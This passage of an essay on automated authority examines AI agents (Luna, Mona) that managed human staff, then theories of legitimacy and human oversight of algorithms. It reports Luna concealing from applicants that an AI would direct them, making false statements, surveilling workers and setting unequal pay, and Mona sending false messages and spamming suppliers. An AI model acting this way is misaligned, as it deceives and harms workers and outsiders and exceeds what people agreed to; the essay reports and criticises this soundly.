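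Both are probably right, but about different decisions. Small choices can explain why a driver finds the work bearable and stays online for another hour. Need better explains why someone accepts new terms that cut their pay. Simmons's point applies here: a person's silence is not consent when dissent would do them too much harm. A student who drives for fun can reject Uber's terms by closing the app, but a parent with rent due may not be able to afford to, even if both enjoy choosing their own route.

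Workers can also have many small choices without having much freedom. Kellogg and colleagues compare Mechanical Turk, where workers compete for each task, with CloudFactory, which offers similar work but limits how much each person can take on. Mechanical Turk workers could choose among tasks all day but had to be constantly on call because of the competition. CloudFactory controlled the flow of work more tightly, but its workers could choose their hours more freely.

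## What happens when an AI agent is the boss?

Uber's app can give a driver only the few kinds of instruction its engineers planned. An AI agent writes its own instructions, so it can ask a worker for anything it can put in a message. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened two businesses with human staff, a shop in that city run by an agent called Luna and a café in Stockholm run by one called Mona.

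Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop, Andon Market, and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. At launch, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (SFist, 2026). Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

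Most of what outsiders know about the two businesses comes from Andon Labs, which has a stake in the subject. In its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, the company calls the safety provided by humans in the loop "a mirage" and says it is building organisations that run without them. But it has also published a long list of its agents' mistakes, which makes its account easier to believe.

### Hiring the staff

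The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the jobs website Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It also says Luna rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Mona, the café's agent, advertised on LinkedIn, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also screened CVs, held phone interviews and made job offers without human help.

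Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that the shop being run by AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse people and put good applicants off. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* also says that Luna withheld the fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone. Human employers also leave unattractive facts out of advertisements, but Luna left out who would be giving the orders. A person who accepts a shop job without knowing that has not agreed to take orders from a machine.

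Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. The company wrote that, "for now," no one's livelihood "depends on an AI's judgment alone."

Luna did set pay rates, however. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. The staff of about three is too small to tell whether sex influenced the rates, but a human manager would at least have had to explain the difference.

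### Rotas, cameras and days off

Luna had trouble with rotas from the start. SFist reports that it forgot to schedule staff around the opening. In The Next Web's version, it lost the rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in.

Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, that it made dozens of decisions a day, including changes to staff schedules, and that most involved no human. It asked "the Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. Luna's account may not be reliable, because the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements among its failings, along with surveillance of workers.

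Luna reviewed footage from the shop's security cameras, saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and updated the employee handbook, according to SUCCESS. In Latour's examples, people decide on a rule and a designer then builds it into an object, but here the same system watched the staff, decided that something was wrong and wrote the rule.

Both agents were very lenient. By the time Andon Labs first posted about them as bosses, they had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says that Luna told people who came late "no worries", granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money.

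The instruction to be easygoing may explain Mona's leniency, but language models also tend to give people what they ask for. Andon Labs' earlier agents ran vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. An agent that gives customers credit because they ask for it will probably also let an employee take Friday off.

This leniency can harm the people it is meant to please. Luna approved a schedule with work on all seven days of the week, which may have broken California labour law. Andon Labs would have been liable as the legal employer. The Hustle writes that Luna "nearly" broke the law, so people presumably corrected the schedule in time.

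### How the dismissal happened

Luna wrote the first version of its handbook six days before it hired the worker it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts nobody else was working, and the shop opened 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

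The worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed but then withdrew permission, and the worker bought them anyway. When the worker later announced another trip, Luna replied "STOP", because nobody else was there to mind the shop. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) takes both incidents from Andon Labs' post of 14 August.

Luna took no action because the handbook had, in Andon Labs' word, "disappeared" from its memory. A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. An agent that runs for months has to keep older material in notes and look it up when needed, and Luna had not looked up the handbook.

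Eventually, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), people at Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but recommended only a warning. The staff then told it that the worker had already received several formal talks and a written warning. After comparing this with the full record, Luna recommended dismissal, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

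Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna advised telling the worker the news in a conversation, which meant that a person had to deliver it. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Accounts differ on the earlier warnings. The Next Web says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' count of 27 late arrivals and no warnings. It also does not explain why people had to tell Luna about a written warning, which Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also mentions. Perhaps people gave the warnings, or Luna gave them after the first post and then lost track of them too.

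Andon Labs described the event as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". "Remind" understates what the company did. It asked Luna a leading question, and when Luna chose a mild penalty, the company supplied a fact that pointed to a harsher one. The company could also have chosen the improvement plan. Luna acted more like a consultant whose client has a fairly clear idea of the right answer.

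Andon Labs does not seem guilty of agency laundering, because it published its own part in the decision. TIME reported the story on the day of the post under a headline that did not mention that part, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). An ordinary employer could follow the same procedure, keep the prompts private, and tell the worker that the AI had decided.

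### Would another model have fired the worker?

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which critics had accused of being too agreeable, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

Three runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one in eight chance of never recommending it in three runs. Still, the results ranged from never recommending dismissal to always recommending it, which suggests that a worker's job could depend on which model the employer uses.

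Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He warned that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" and to follow goals. The replays are poor evidence for that worry, because a better model may simply read the record more accurately. Many managers would have reached the same conclusion from this record.

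The search for a replacement makes ruthlessness look even less likely. The leading candidate had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous worker, they recommended checking references first in 18 replays. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's references. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 replays. The candidate was rejected only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

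In both cases the recommendation became stricter after people pointed out a reason for strictness. The agents seem to have leaned towards whatever the latest message stressed. This is a different weakness from ruthlessness and may be easier for an employer to exploit.

### Did the staff do what they were told?

An employee who had worked part-time at Andon Market since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His co-worker's dismissal had not unsettled him, because the co-worker had been unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that the shop was losing money. The Hustle put its losses at $62,000 after four months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

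The baristas in Stockholm mocked Mona's decisions more openly than most employees could mock a human manager and keep their jobs. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' post, which Willison (2026) quotes.

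People at the shop sometimes deferred to Luna even when it was absent. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an app payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to buy two mugs. Selling a mug for cash would clearly have served the shop's purpose better, so the employee seems to have been obeying a rule. But the employee may have had no till, or may not have cared enough about the sale to take a risk.

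Such stories cannot show how readily people obey an AI boss. They involve only a few employees, and the company or a journalist chose which incidents to recount. Nobody has reported what share of Luna's instructions the employees followed. No similar shop had a human manager, so nobody knows whether the late worker would have been more punctual with a human in charge. The coins experiment, by comparison, varied only who had supposedly chosen the rule.

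The arrangement may also have reduced obedience in some ways and increased it in others. Guaranteed pay and legal protection removed much of the pressure that makes a ride-hailing driver accept a bad trip, so staff at an ordinary company might obey an agent more. But the staff knew that Luna was acting for a human employer, Andon Labs, and some of their compliance may have been deference to the company. Frequent visits from reporters and curious customers also gave them reasons to behave well or badly that had nothing to do with their manager. A better test would record every instruction in an ordinary business and have a human write half of them under the agent's name.

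### How an agent's orders differ from a fixed rule

| | Traffic light | Uber's app, about 2015 | Luna and Mona |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can tell people to do | Stop or go | Mainly which trips to take | Anything that fits in a message |
| Reasons it gives | None | Few, and no fare or destination | Often, though sometimes mistaken |
| Room for argument | None | Standard replies by email | A worker can object, and often wins |
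| Stability | The same meaning every day | Changes when the company changes it | Can change or disappear unannounced |

Baristas who take Mona's instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service, have to judge each message afresh. They have no list of signals to learn once and look up later, as drivers do in the traffic code. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that Mona once told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that did not exist. A false message from an agent can read just like a true one, much as Horizon's false shortfalls looked like real ones.

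Reasons help workers catch some of these errors. The baristas knew enough about eggs to reject Mona's suggestion about the oven. When workers can check the reason for an order, they can treat the order as advice and reject it if it is bad. They have less protection when the agent gives a reason they cannot check, and the experiment on moral dilemmas suggests that a machine has more influence when it justifies its answers.

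Employees could evidently talk Luna into a day off, which makes an agent a kinder boss than a dispatch algorithm that counts every refusal equally. But an agent that can be persuaded also favours people who are good at asking. An employee who never asks for leave ends up covering for one who always does, and written leave rules exist partly to prevent that.

Wikipedia's editors negotiated more lasting limits on ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism and could overrule human editors. It caught about 70 per cent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) studied weeks of public debate over whether to approve it. After editors objected, the developers refined its rules, limited its powers and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. These changes protected every editor from then on, whereas a concession from Luna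 helped one employee and lasted only as long as it stayed in Luna's memory.

Another of these differences is that an AI boss can forget what it has already done. A speed bump works without memory, and a human manager who forgets the handbook usually has colleagues who remember it. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's repeated orders on its limited context window. She said that once an earlier order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" it.

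For employees, this means a rule can lapse without anyone repealing it and then take effect again. If Luna really gave no warnings, its rule on lateness was hardly a social rule in Hart's sense, because nobody used it to criticise latecomers. A worker who had often heard "no worries" after arriving late could reasonably think nobody cared, and then be fired for those same late arrivals. Human managers can be just as inconsistent, but they are usually aware of it.

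The model behind the agent's name can also change. By August, according to The Star, Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8. On 2 December a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) showed the shop's tablet with Luna's name above "Claude Fable 5.2". If the replays are any guide, each change could have altered how strictly Luna treated the staff, even though their boss was nominally the same.

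### Other agents, and people who ask a chatbot

*Episode 7*, a Metacast podcast transcript, describes another company, HurumoAI, whose AI agents hired a person. She accepted a job of 20 hours a week, on her own schedule and at the top of the advertised salary range. Her contract said that the company would record all its meetings and calls for a podcast, so she knew she was joining a show. As evidence about ordinary work, her case has the same weakness as Andon Market.

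Agents also make demands on people who don't work for them. Mona applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison, a software developer, considers this unethical because it takes time from people who did not agree to take part. He wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would probably have kept the sketch from being sent, but it would also have removed much of the autonomy that Andon Labs set out to test. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that even with that autonomy, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days by November, and that on many days running Mona cost at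 least as much as the café took in.

A chatbot can acquire authority without anyone appointing it as a boss if people treat its advice as final. In Fortune, Gilman (2025) warned that managers may be asking AI whether to fire people, and quoted an expert who thought that companies without training and clear guidelines risked unfair decisions. Records of real conversations could show how often people ask chatbots for such decisions, but not whether they act on the answers after the chat ends.

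A manager who privately consults a chatbot about dismissing an employee follows nearly the same procedure as Andon Labs did in August. In both cases, a person asks an AI whether the employee is the right fit, supplies some of the facts, receives a recommendation and carries out the dismissal. The main difference is that Luna had a name, a handbook and a shop, so everyone called it the boss. The manager's employee may never learn that a machine was involved.

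## When does an automated directive have a right to be obeyed?

An employee whose manager dismisses them on a chatbot's advice will probably leave as told. The decision then has de facto authority, but it is unclear whether anyone had a right to make it that way. Philosophers have proposed several tests of such a right, mostly with governments in mind, and the tests give different results for machines.

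### Raz's service conception

Under Raz's test, the best known, a directive has authority over people who would follow their own reasons better by treating it as binding. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this a "service" conception in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, because such an authority serves those reasons.

Treating a red light as binding means letting it replace your own judgment of the traffic. A driver who only weighs the light alongside their own judgment will still cross whenever they feel confident enough, including when they are wrong. Raz also limited the claim to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself, so a program that chose better spouses than people do would not acquire authority over whom they marry.

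Raz (1985) explains in *The Obligation to Obey* that a law can pass this test because its makers know more or because it coordinates people. His example of knowledge is a safety regulation for dangerous tools, written by experts whose judgment is more reliable than the worker's. His example of coordination is a ban on barbecues in a damaged beauty spot. One visitor who gives up barbecues achieves nothing, but a ban that most people follow might let the place recover, so each visitor gains a reason to comply.

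A traffic light at a busy junction has a right to be obeyed mainly because it coordinates drivers. They want to get home without hitting anyone, and they manage this better by following a shared signal than by each judging the gaps. The light's authority also rests a little on knowledge, since engineers have worked out how long people need to clear the junction. But if the signal sticks on red, waiting no longer helps drivers do what they have reason to do, and the light loses its authority until someone repairs it.

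The case of the driver on an empty road at 3 a.m. is harder. Raz points out that lawmakers have to keep rules simple enough for people to understand and courts to enforce, so a person may sometimes have no reason to follow a particular detail. He adds that a breach nobody learns about generally does not weaken the government. Both points suggest that the driver may go.

But the driver has to judge whether the road is empty, and can be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver meets 1,000 red lights a year on roads that look clear and waits 30 seconds at each, or a little over eight hours a year. If the driver would overlook an unlit cyclist at one light in 1,000, always waiting takes about eight hours for each mistake it prevents, which is probably worth it. With a mile of flat road in view, as at Neubrandenburg, the driver might make that mistake once in a million lights, and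 preventing it would take more than 8,000 hours of waiting.

So the same traffic light can have authority over one driver and not another. Raz accepts this, saying that the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals is not subject to the law's authority on drug safety. But in practice, confident drivers are not always good judges of the road. Raz replies to worries of this kind that people also make mistakes by obeying, and have done terrible things out of a misguided sense of duty to obey.

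Other philosophers think the driver has some reason to stop even on a clear road. *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* (Klosko, 2024) discusses Laura Valentini's argument that stopping at a red light in the desert at night shows respect for fellow citizens, who are committed to the rule of law. Valentini concedes that the resulting obligation may be no stronger than the one to queue at a bus stop. Klosko doubts that many people think of the law this way. He suggests that citizens generally have to set their own views aside because the state has to settle the details of shared rules. On his account, the driver feels they should stop because of this general need to defer. He admits that people may reasonably disagree about the case.

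The most serious objection to Raz is that being useful does not give anyone a right to command. *The Role of Authority* argues this, and says we should look instead at practices in which people are teachers, parents or chefs. A navigation app may find far better routes than a driver would, but a driver who ignores it wrongs nobody. A similar objection is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. The first objection seems right about the app, whose directions are advice. It has less force for a traffic signal, because a driver who ignores the signal endangers people who are relying on it.

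### The anarchist's objection

Philosophical anarchists hold that no directive binds anyone merely because somebody issued it. They need not want to abolish the state or remove traffic lights. Robert Paul Wolff defined obedience as doing what someone tells you to do because they tell you to do it. He thought obedience was incompatible with moral autonomy, which requires people to take responsibility for deciding how to act.

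In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) sets Wolff's argument against Raz's account. The Razian answer is that people can use their own judgment to decide when they would do better to defer. A driver who decides to trust the signals at busy junctions has taken responsibility for that choice, much as a patient does when following a good doctor's advice.

A. John Simmons, more moderate than Wolff, allowed that consent could bind people to obey but argued that hardly anyone has consented. *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism* objects that Simmons assumes authority has only one possible ground, when it might have several.

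Raz and the anarchist disagree less in practice than they seem to. Raz also denies that there is a general obligation to obey the law, even in a just state. He writes that he would be insulted if anyone suggested that he refrained from murder out of respect for the law. An anarchist stops at a busy junction because a lorry is coming. The two views differ in practice only when the directive is nearly the only reason left to act. People who follow a program's instruction without knowing what it is for are often in that situation.

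### What, how and who

Raz's test is mainly about whether following a directive produces good results. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that good results are not enough when some people use machines to exercise power over others. His term "automatic authorities" covers computer systems that substantially determine what people may know and have, and what options they get.

For Lazar, one person has power over another if they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. Such power raises three objections even if its holder means well. It can restrict people's freedom, it puts them in an unequal relationship, and it can stop a community from shaping its own life together. Answering these objections takes three standards:

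- The power must serve a justified purpose ("what").
- Its holder must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, letting people understand decisions and allowing them to contest them ("how").
- Its holder must be someone entitled to decide ("who").

The third standard is the easiest to overlook. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the tracing that health workers did by hand. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to public health authorities.

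Explanations matter mainly to the second standard. In an earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar considers the objection that we trust doctors without having them explain every decision. He replies that medicine offers evidence that treatments work, grounds for trust, and doctors who want what their patients want. These are often missing from automated decisions. For example, if a judge jails a defendant because software predicts a new arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested if released.

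Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that automation often changes who has power. The company that made COMPAS, for example, gained influence over decisions about pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state. Their argument answers the objection that most automated systems carry out powers that people already accept. They report a version of this objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that AI creates no new need for legitimation if it works within an already coercive system and does not make the coercion more pervasive.

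But Stone and Mittelstadt also assume that a power the law already grants, such as an employer's power to hire and fire, needs no new justification. This is a sensible limit. A shop owner gains no new power over the staff by moving the rota from a whiteboard to a spreadsheet, but someone does gain new power if the software's supplier starts to determine who gets enough hours to live on.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

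A system could meet the first of these standards so well that people stop insisting on the others. John Danaher calls a system of government "algocratic" when algorithms organise the information used to make decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he worries less about secrecy than about opacity, which remains even if a government publishes everything but nobody can understand it.

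Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making because it reduces people's ability to take part in decisions and understand them, and legitimacy requires both. He adapted the argument from David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, who, like algorithms, may make better decisions for reasons that other people cannot assess.

Danaher's example is the storage system in Amazon's warehouses. Workers know its purpose but cannot follow how it works. He fears that public decisions could become equally hard to follow, one convenient system at a time. He does not think a general description is enough to prevent this, because citizens who know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders cannot examine or criticise the factors it uses.

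These systems can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be less biased than officials, so he does not conclude that governments should scrap them. But he does not say how much comprehension a government may give up for a given gain in accuracy.

Chomanski (2022) finds the demand for comprehension more plausible in a weaker form, in which opacity is only a reason to think a decision is less legitimate. He also points out that human decision-makers are not transparent. He imagines a queen who tries a defendant carefully but is partly swayed by things unrelated to the evidence. Since the defendant cannot inspect her mind, he may be no better placed than someone judged by an opaque program.

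This is a good reply to anyone who compares an opaque program with an ideal judge. But Chomanski also shows why publishing the code would not satisfy Danaher. He describes a town that holds a public consultation in a place people can reach only by helicopter, so everyone may attend but few can afford to. A program that anyone could understand after years of expensive study is open in the same sense, and poorer people, whom governments often subject to such programs, are the least able to pay. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, similarly warns that explanations can leave people dependent on experts, and proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny instead.

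Volkov (2025) makes a deeper criticism in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. An official who hides the reasons for a decision breaches a duty of this kind, but an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. Volkov therefore thinks that anyone who considers algocracy illegitimate needs a new argument. His criticism is strongest when applied to an imaginary government run by algorithms alone. Today the system is nearly always chosen by an agency or company, which can have the duties that the software lacks.

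### Evidence and democratic will

Rubel and colleagues agree that citizens need to understand government policies, but they think a policy can be legitimate in two ways. Either it is good and people have sound reasons to believe so, or citizens support it through a fair democratic process. The two can also combine, so a policy with excellent evidence behind it needs less democratic support. Their view builds on that of the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argued that neither is enough alone, because voters can support harmful policies and, for most political decisions, nobody has enough evidence to show which option is best. Peter's second point also weakens Raz's test, since it is hard to tell whether a government's directives help people comply with their reasons if nobody knows what those reasons require.

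The main example is PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur and draws red boxes on a map for police to patrol. During a trial in Santa Cruz, California, burglaries in July 2011 were 27 per cent lower than in the previous July. One good month cannot show that the software worked, and a RAND Corporation test of a similar system found no statistically significant effect on crime. Some officers stayed in the boxes and questioned people there, which slowed responses to emergencies. Los Angeles police flew helicopters over the boxes, which measured only 500 feet on each side.

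Rubel and colleagues argue that the police were using evidence about one task to justify others. A forecast of burglaries does not show that a person standing in a red box is a criminal or that a helicopter will deter anyone. Citizens who hear that the software "works" cannot form a sound opinion of how the police are using it.

The hardest problem for this view is that citizens know little about most policies, whether or not software is involved. Chomanski cites research suggesting that this ignorance is rational, since one vote rarely changes anything and learning takes time. If legitimacy required most people to have well-founded beliefs about each policy, few governments would be legitimate. Rubel and colleagues reply that not everyone has to understand every policy, and that legitimacy comes in degrees. They decline to say whether PredPol is illegitimate overall. This caution makes their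 view more reasonable but less useful to a city council deciding whether to buy the software.

### Seeming fair and being fair

A survey cannot show whether a directive passes any of these tests. Perceived legitimacy is a separate matter, which psychologists have studied mainly because it may explain why people comply.

For *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be punished. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

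Tyler's evidence was a correlation between answers to survey questions. Law-abiding people may think better of the police, and people who break the law may not admit it. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had still not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey. Experiments have given mixed results even on whether fair treatment improves opinions of the police. When police in Queensland, Australia, followed a courteous script at roadside breath tests, drivers viewed them more favourably. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers were less satisfied when police used the new approach.

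In 2022, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to judge short descriptions of public decisions made by humans or algorithms. Participants considered an algorithm more legitimate when a human supervised it, even if it was likely to make significant errors. The study measured opinions, not obedience, but the result is worrying because it suggests that an agency could make a bad system more acceptable by adding a supervisor who does not correct its mistakes.

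Stone and Mittelstadt give further reasons why a system can seem legitimate without being so. People become reluctant to question anything they use every day, computers look objective, large amounts of data impress people, and companies often keep their methods private. Human institutions can also mislead the public, which regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding until their misconduct came to light.

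The appearance of good government may be enough to win acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise authority when its decisions appear reasoned, they can identify who made them, and someone will answer for them. Suppose a platform gives every deactivated driver a polite explanation, a named reviewer and an appeal, but the reviewer spends ten seconds on each case and confirms 99 in 100 deactivations. The procedure would appear to meet all three conditions, and drivers might complain less, even though the reviewer had corrected hardly any decisions.

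Public opinion is still useful because, as Stone and Mittelstadt note, companies need public support, so campaigners can use a loss of perceived legitimacy to force changes. But Klosko observes that Tyler explained people's feelings of obligation and said relatively little about the moral reasons behind them. Even if a survey showed that 90 per cent of drivers accept a rule, the other 10 per cent could be right to reject it.

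### Three cases

Three examples show how much the choice of test matters: a traffic light, the automatic deactivation of a driver's account (based on Uber's practice in about 2015), and a rota set by an AI supervisor (based on Luna's at Andon Market).

| Test | Traffic light | Automatic deactivation | AI supervisor's rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people comply better with their own reasons by following it? | Yes in traffic, doubtful on a clear road, no if faulty | Hardly applies to the deactivation itself | Yes when it coordinates shifts, no when it is unworkable |
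| Are its purpose, procedure and source of authority all sound? | Mostly | Reasonable purpose, poor procedure, disputed authority | Reasonable purpose, erratic procedure, authority borrowed from the employer |
| Can people understand it and take part? | Yes, though few know how engineers set the timing | Barely | Partly, by sending messages |
| Does good evidence or a democratic decision support it? | Usually both | Weak evidence and no vote | Weak evidence and no vote |
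| Did people consent? | Rarely | Formally, sometimes from need | Yes, if they knew who would direct them |

A working traffic light at a busy junction passes every test except the anarchist's, since the anarchist thinks the reason to stop is the traffic, not the light. Elected authorities are responsible for the signal, anyone can learn the rule, and a driver who ignores it can explain why in court.

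The theories differ most clearly on deactivation. On Raz's account there is little to assess, because a deactivated driver has no directive left to follow. Raz notes that one can penalise people without having authority over them, and that governments do much of their work through economic power. Uber could similarly say that it commanded nobody and only ended a business relationship. The rating threshold that drivers had to meet looks more like a directive, but it could lead them to focus more on their scores than on their passengers.

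Lazar's standards fit this case better, because they apply to power whether or not it takes the form of a command. Removing dangerous drivers is a good purpose, but the procedure was poor because drivers had little chance to contest unfair ratings. Uber's right to decide depends partly on whether its contracts and the law had already given it that power, which drivers disputed when they claimed to be employees. Danaher's argument is about public decisions and applies to a private company only by analogy, though a driver who cannot find out why the work stopped has much the same complaint as a citizen who cannot find out the reasons for a public decision.

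Uber has some claim to be obeyed because drivers accepted its terms, but the strength of that claim depends on what alternatives they had. Raz says the only time he did anything like consenting to the state was during his military service, when he would have faced a court martial for refusing the oath, and he does not think it ever bound him. A driver with rent due faces a milder threat, but it still raises the question of whether consent given under pressure is binding.

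A rota is closer to a traffic light. Staff want to know who is opening the shop, and any workable rota is better than three people guessing, so Luna's rota has real authority under Raz's test on an ordinary day. That authority does not cover a schedule with work on all seven days, or a day for which Luna has lost the rota. Luna does worse on Lazar's second standard, because an agent that forgets its own rules cannot reliably treat like cases alike. It does better than Uber's app on participation, since an employee who objects to a shift can often get it changed.

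An anarchist who accepts consent as a source of authority would probably rank the cases differently from everyone else. An employee who took the job knowing that an AI would set the hours has agreed to follow the rota, within the limits of the law and the contract. The driver waiting at a red light at 3 a.m. has made no such agreement, even though a public authority installed the light and its rule hasn't changed for decades. Raz would accept that the employee's promise counts for something, but he would still ask whether the rota helps the shop's staff do what they already have reason to do.

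## Which kinds of oversight keep automated authority in check?

The usual remedy for bad directives from an automated system is to have a person review what the software proposes and approve or stop it. Legislators like this arrangement because an agency or company keeps most of the software's speed while a human makes the final decision. But it protects people only if the reviewer can tell a bad directive from a good one, which reviewers often cannot do.

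### Green's case against the human reviewer

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Many of the laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but this leaves it to people already harmed by a decision to seek the review. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were,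 and American judges, as in Kentucky, often overruled advice to release defendants. Policies on meaningful review usually call for reviewers to understand the system, but Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong answers more.

He also sees a contradiction in this approach. Agencies typically adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

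Having a reviewer can also make a bad system easier to defend. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers may well have been careless, but the chief and the companies behind the software were responsible for its use.

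Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone and proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to publish its reasons for adopting a system, along with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved the case. These rules would probably have kept Detroit from using its software. They work better for a risk score, which does the same job every day, than for an AI agent, whose next instruction nobody can read in advance.

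### Do reviewers catch errors?

Much of Green's evidence comes from older prediction software, but recent experiments with AI agents and chatbots support the same conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the code contained a "silent" defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

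Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent after participants saw the results of their first three solutions, although some of that improvement may be due to practice.

The most worrying result is how quickly people relax. Right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The samples are tiny, but they suggest a problem for anyone who supervises a fairly reliable agent, since most of what the supervisor reads will be fine.

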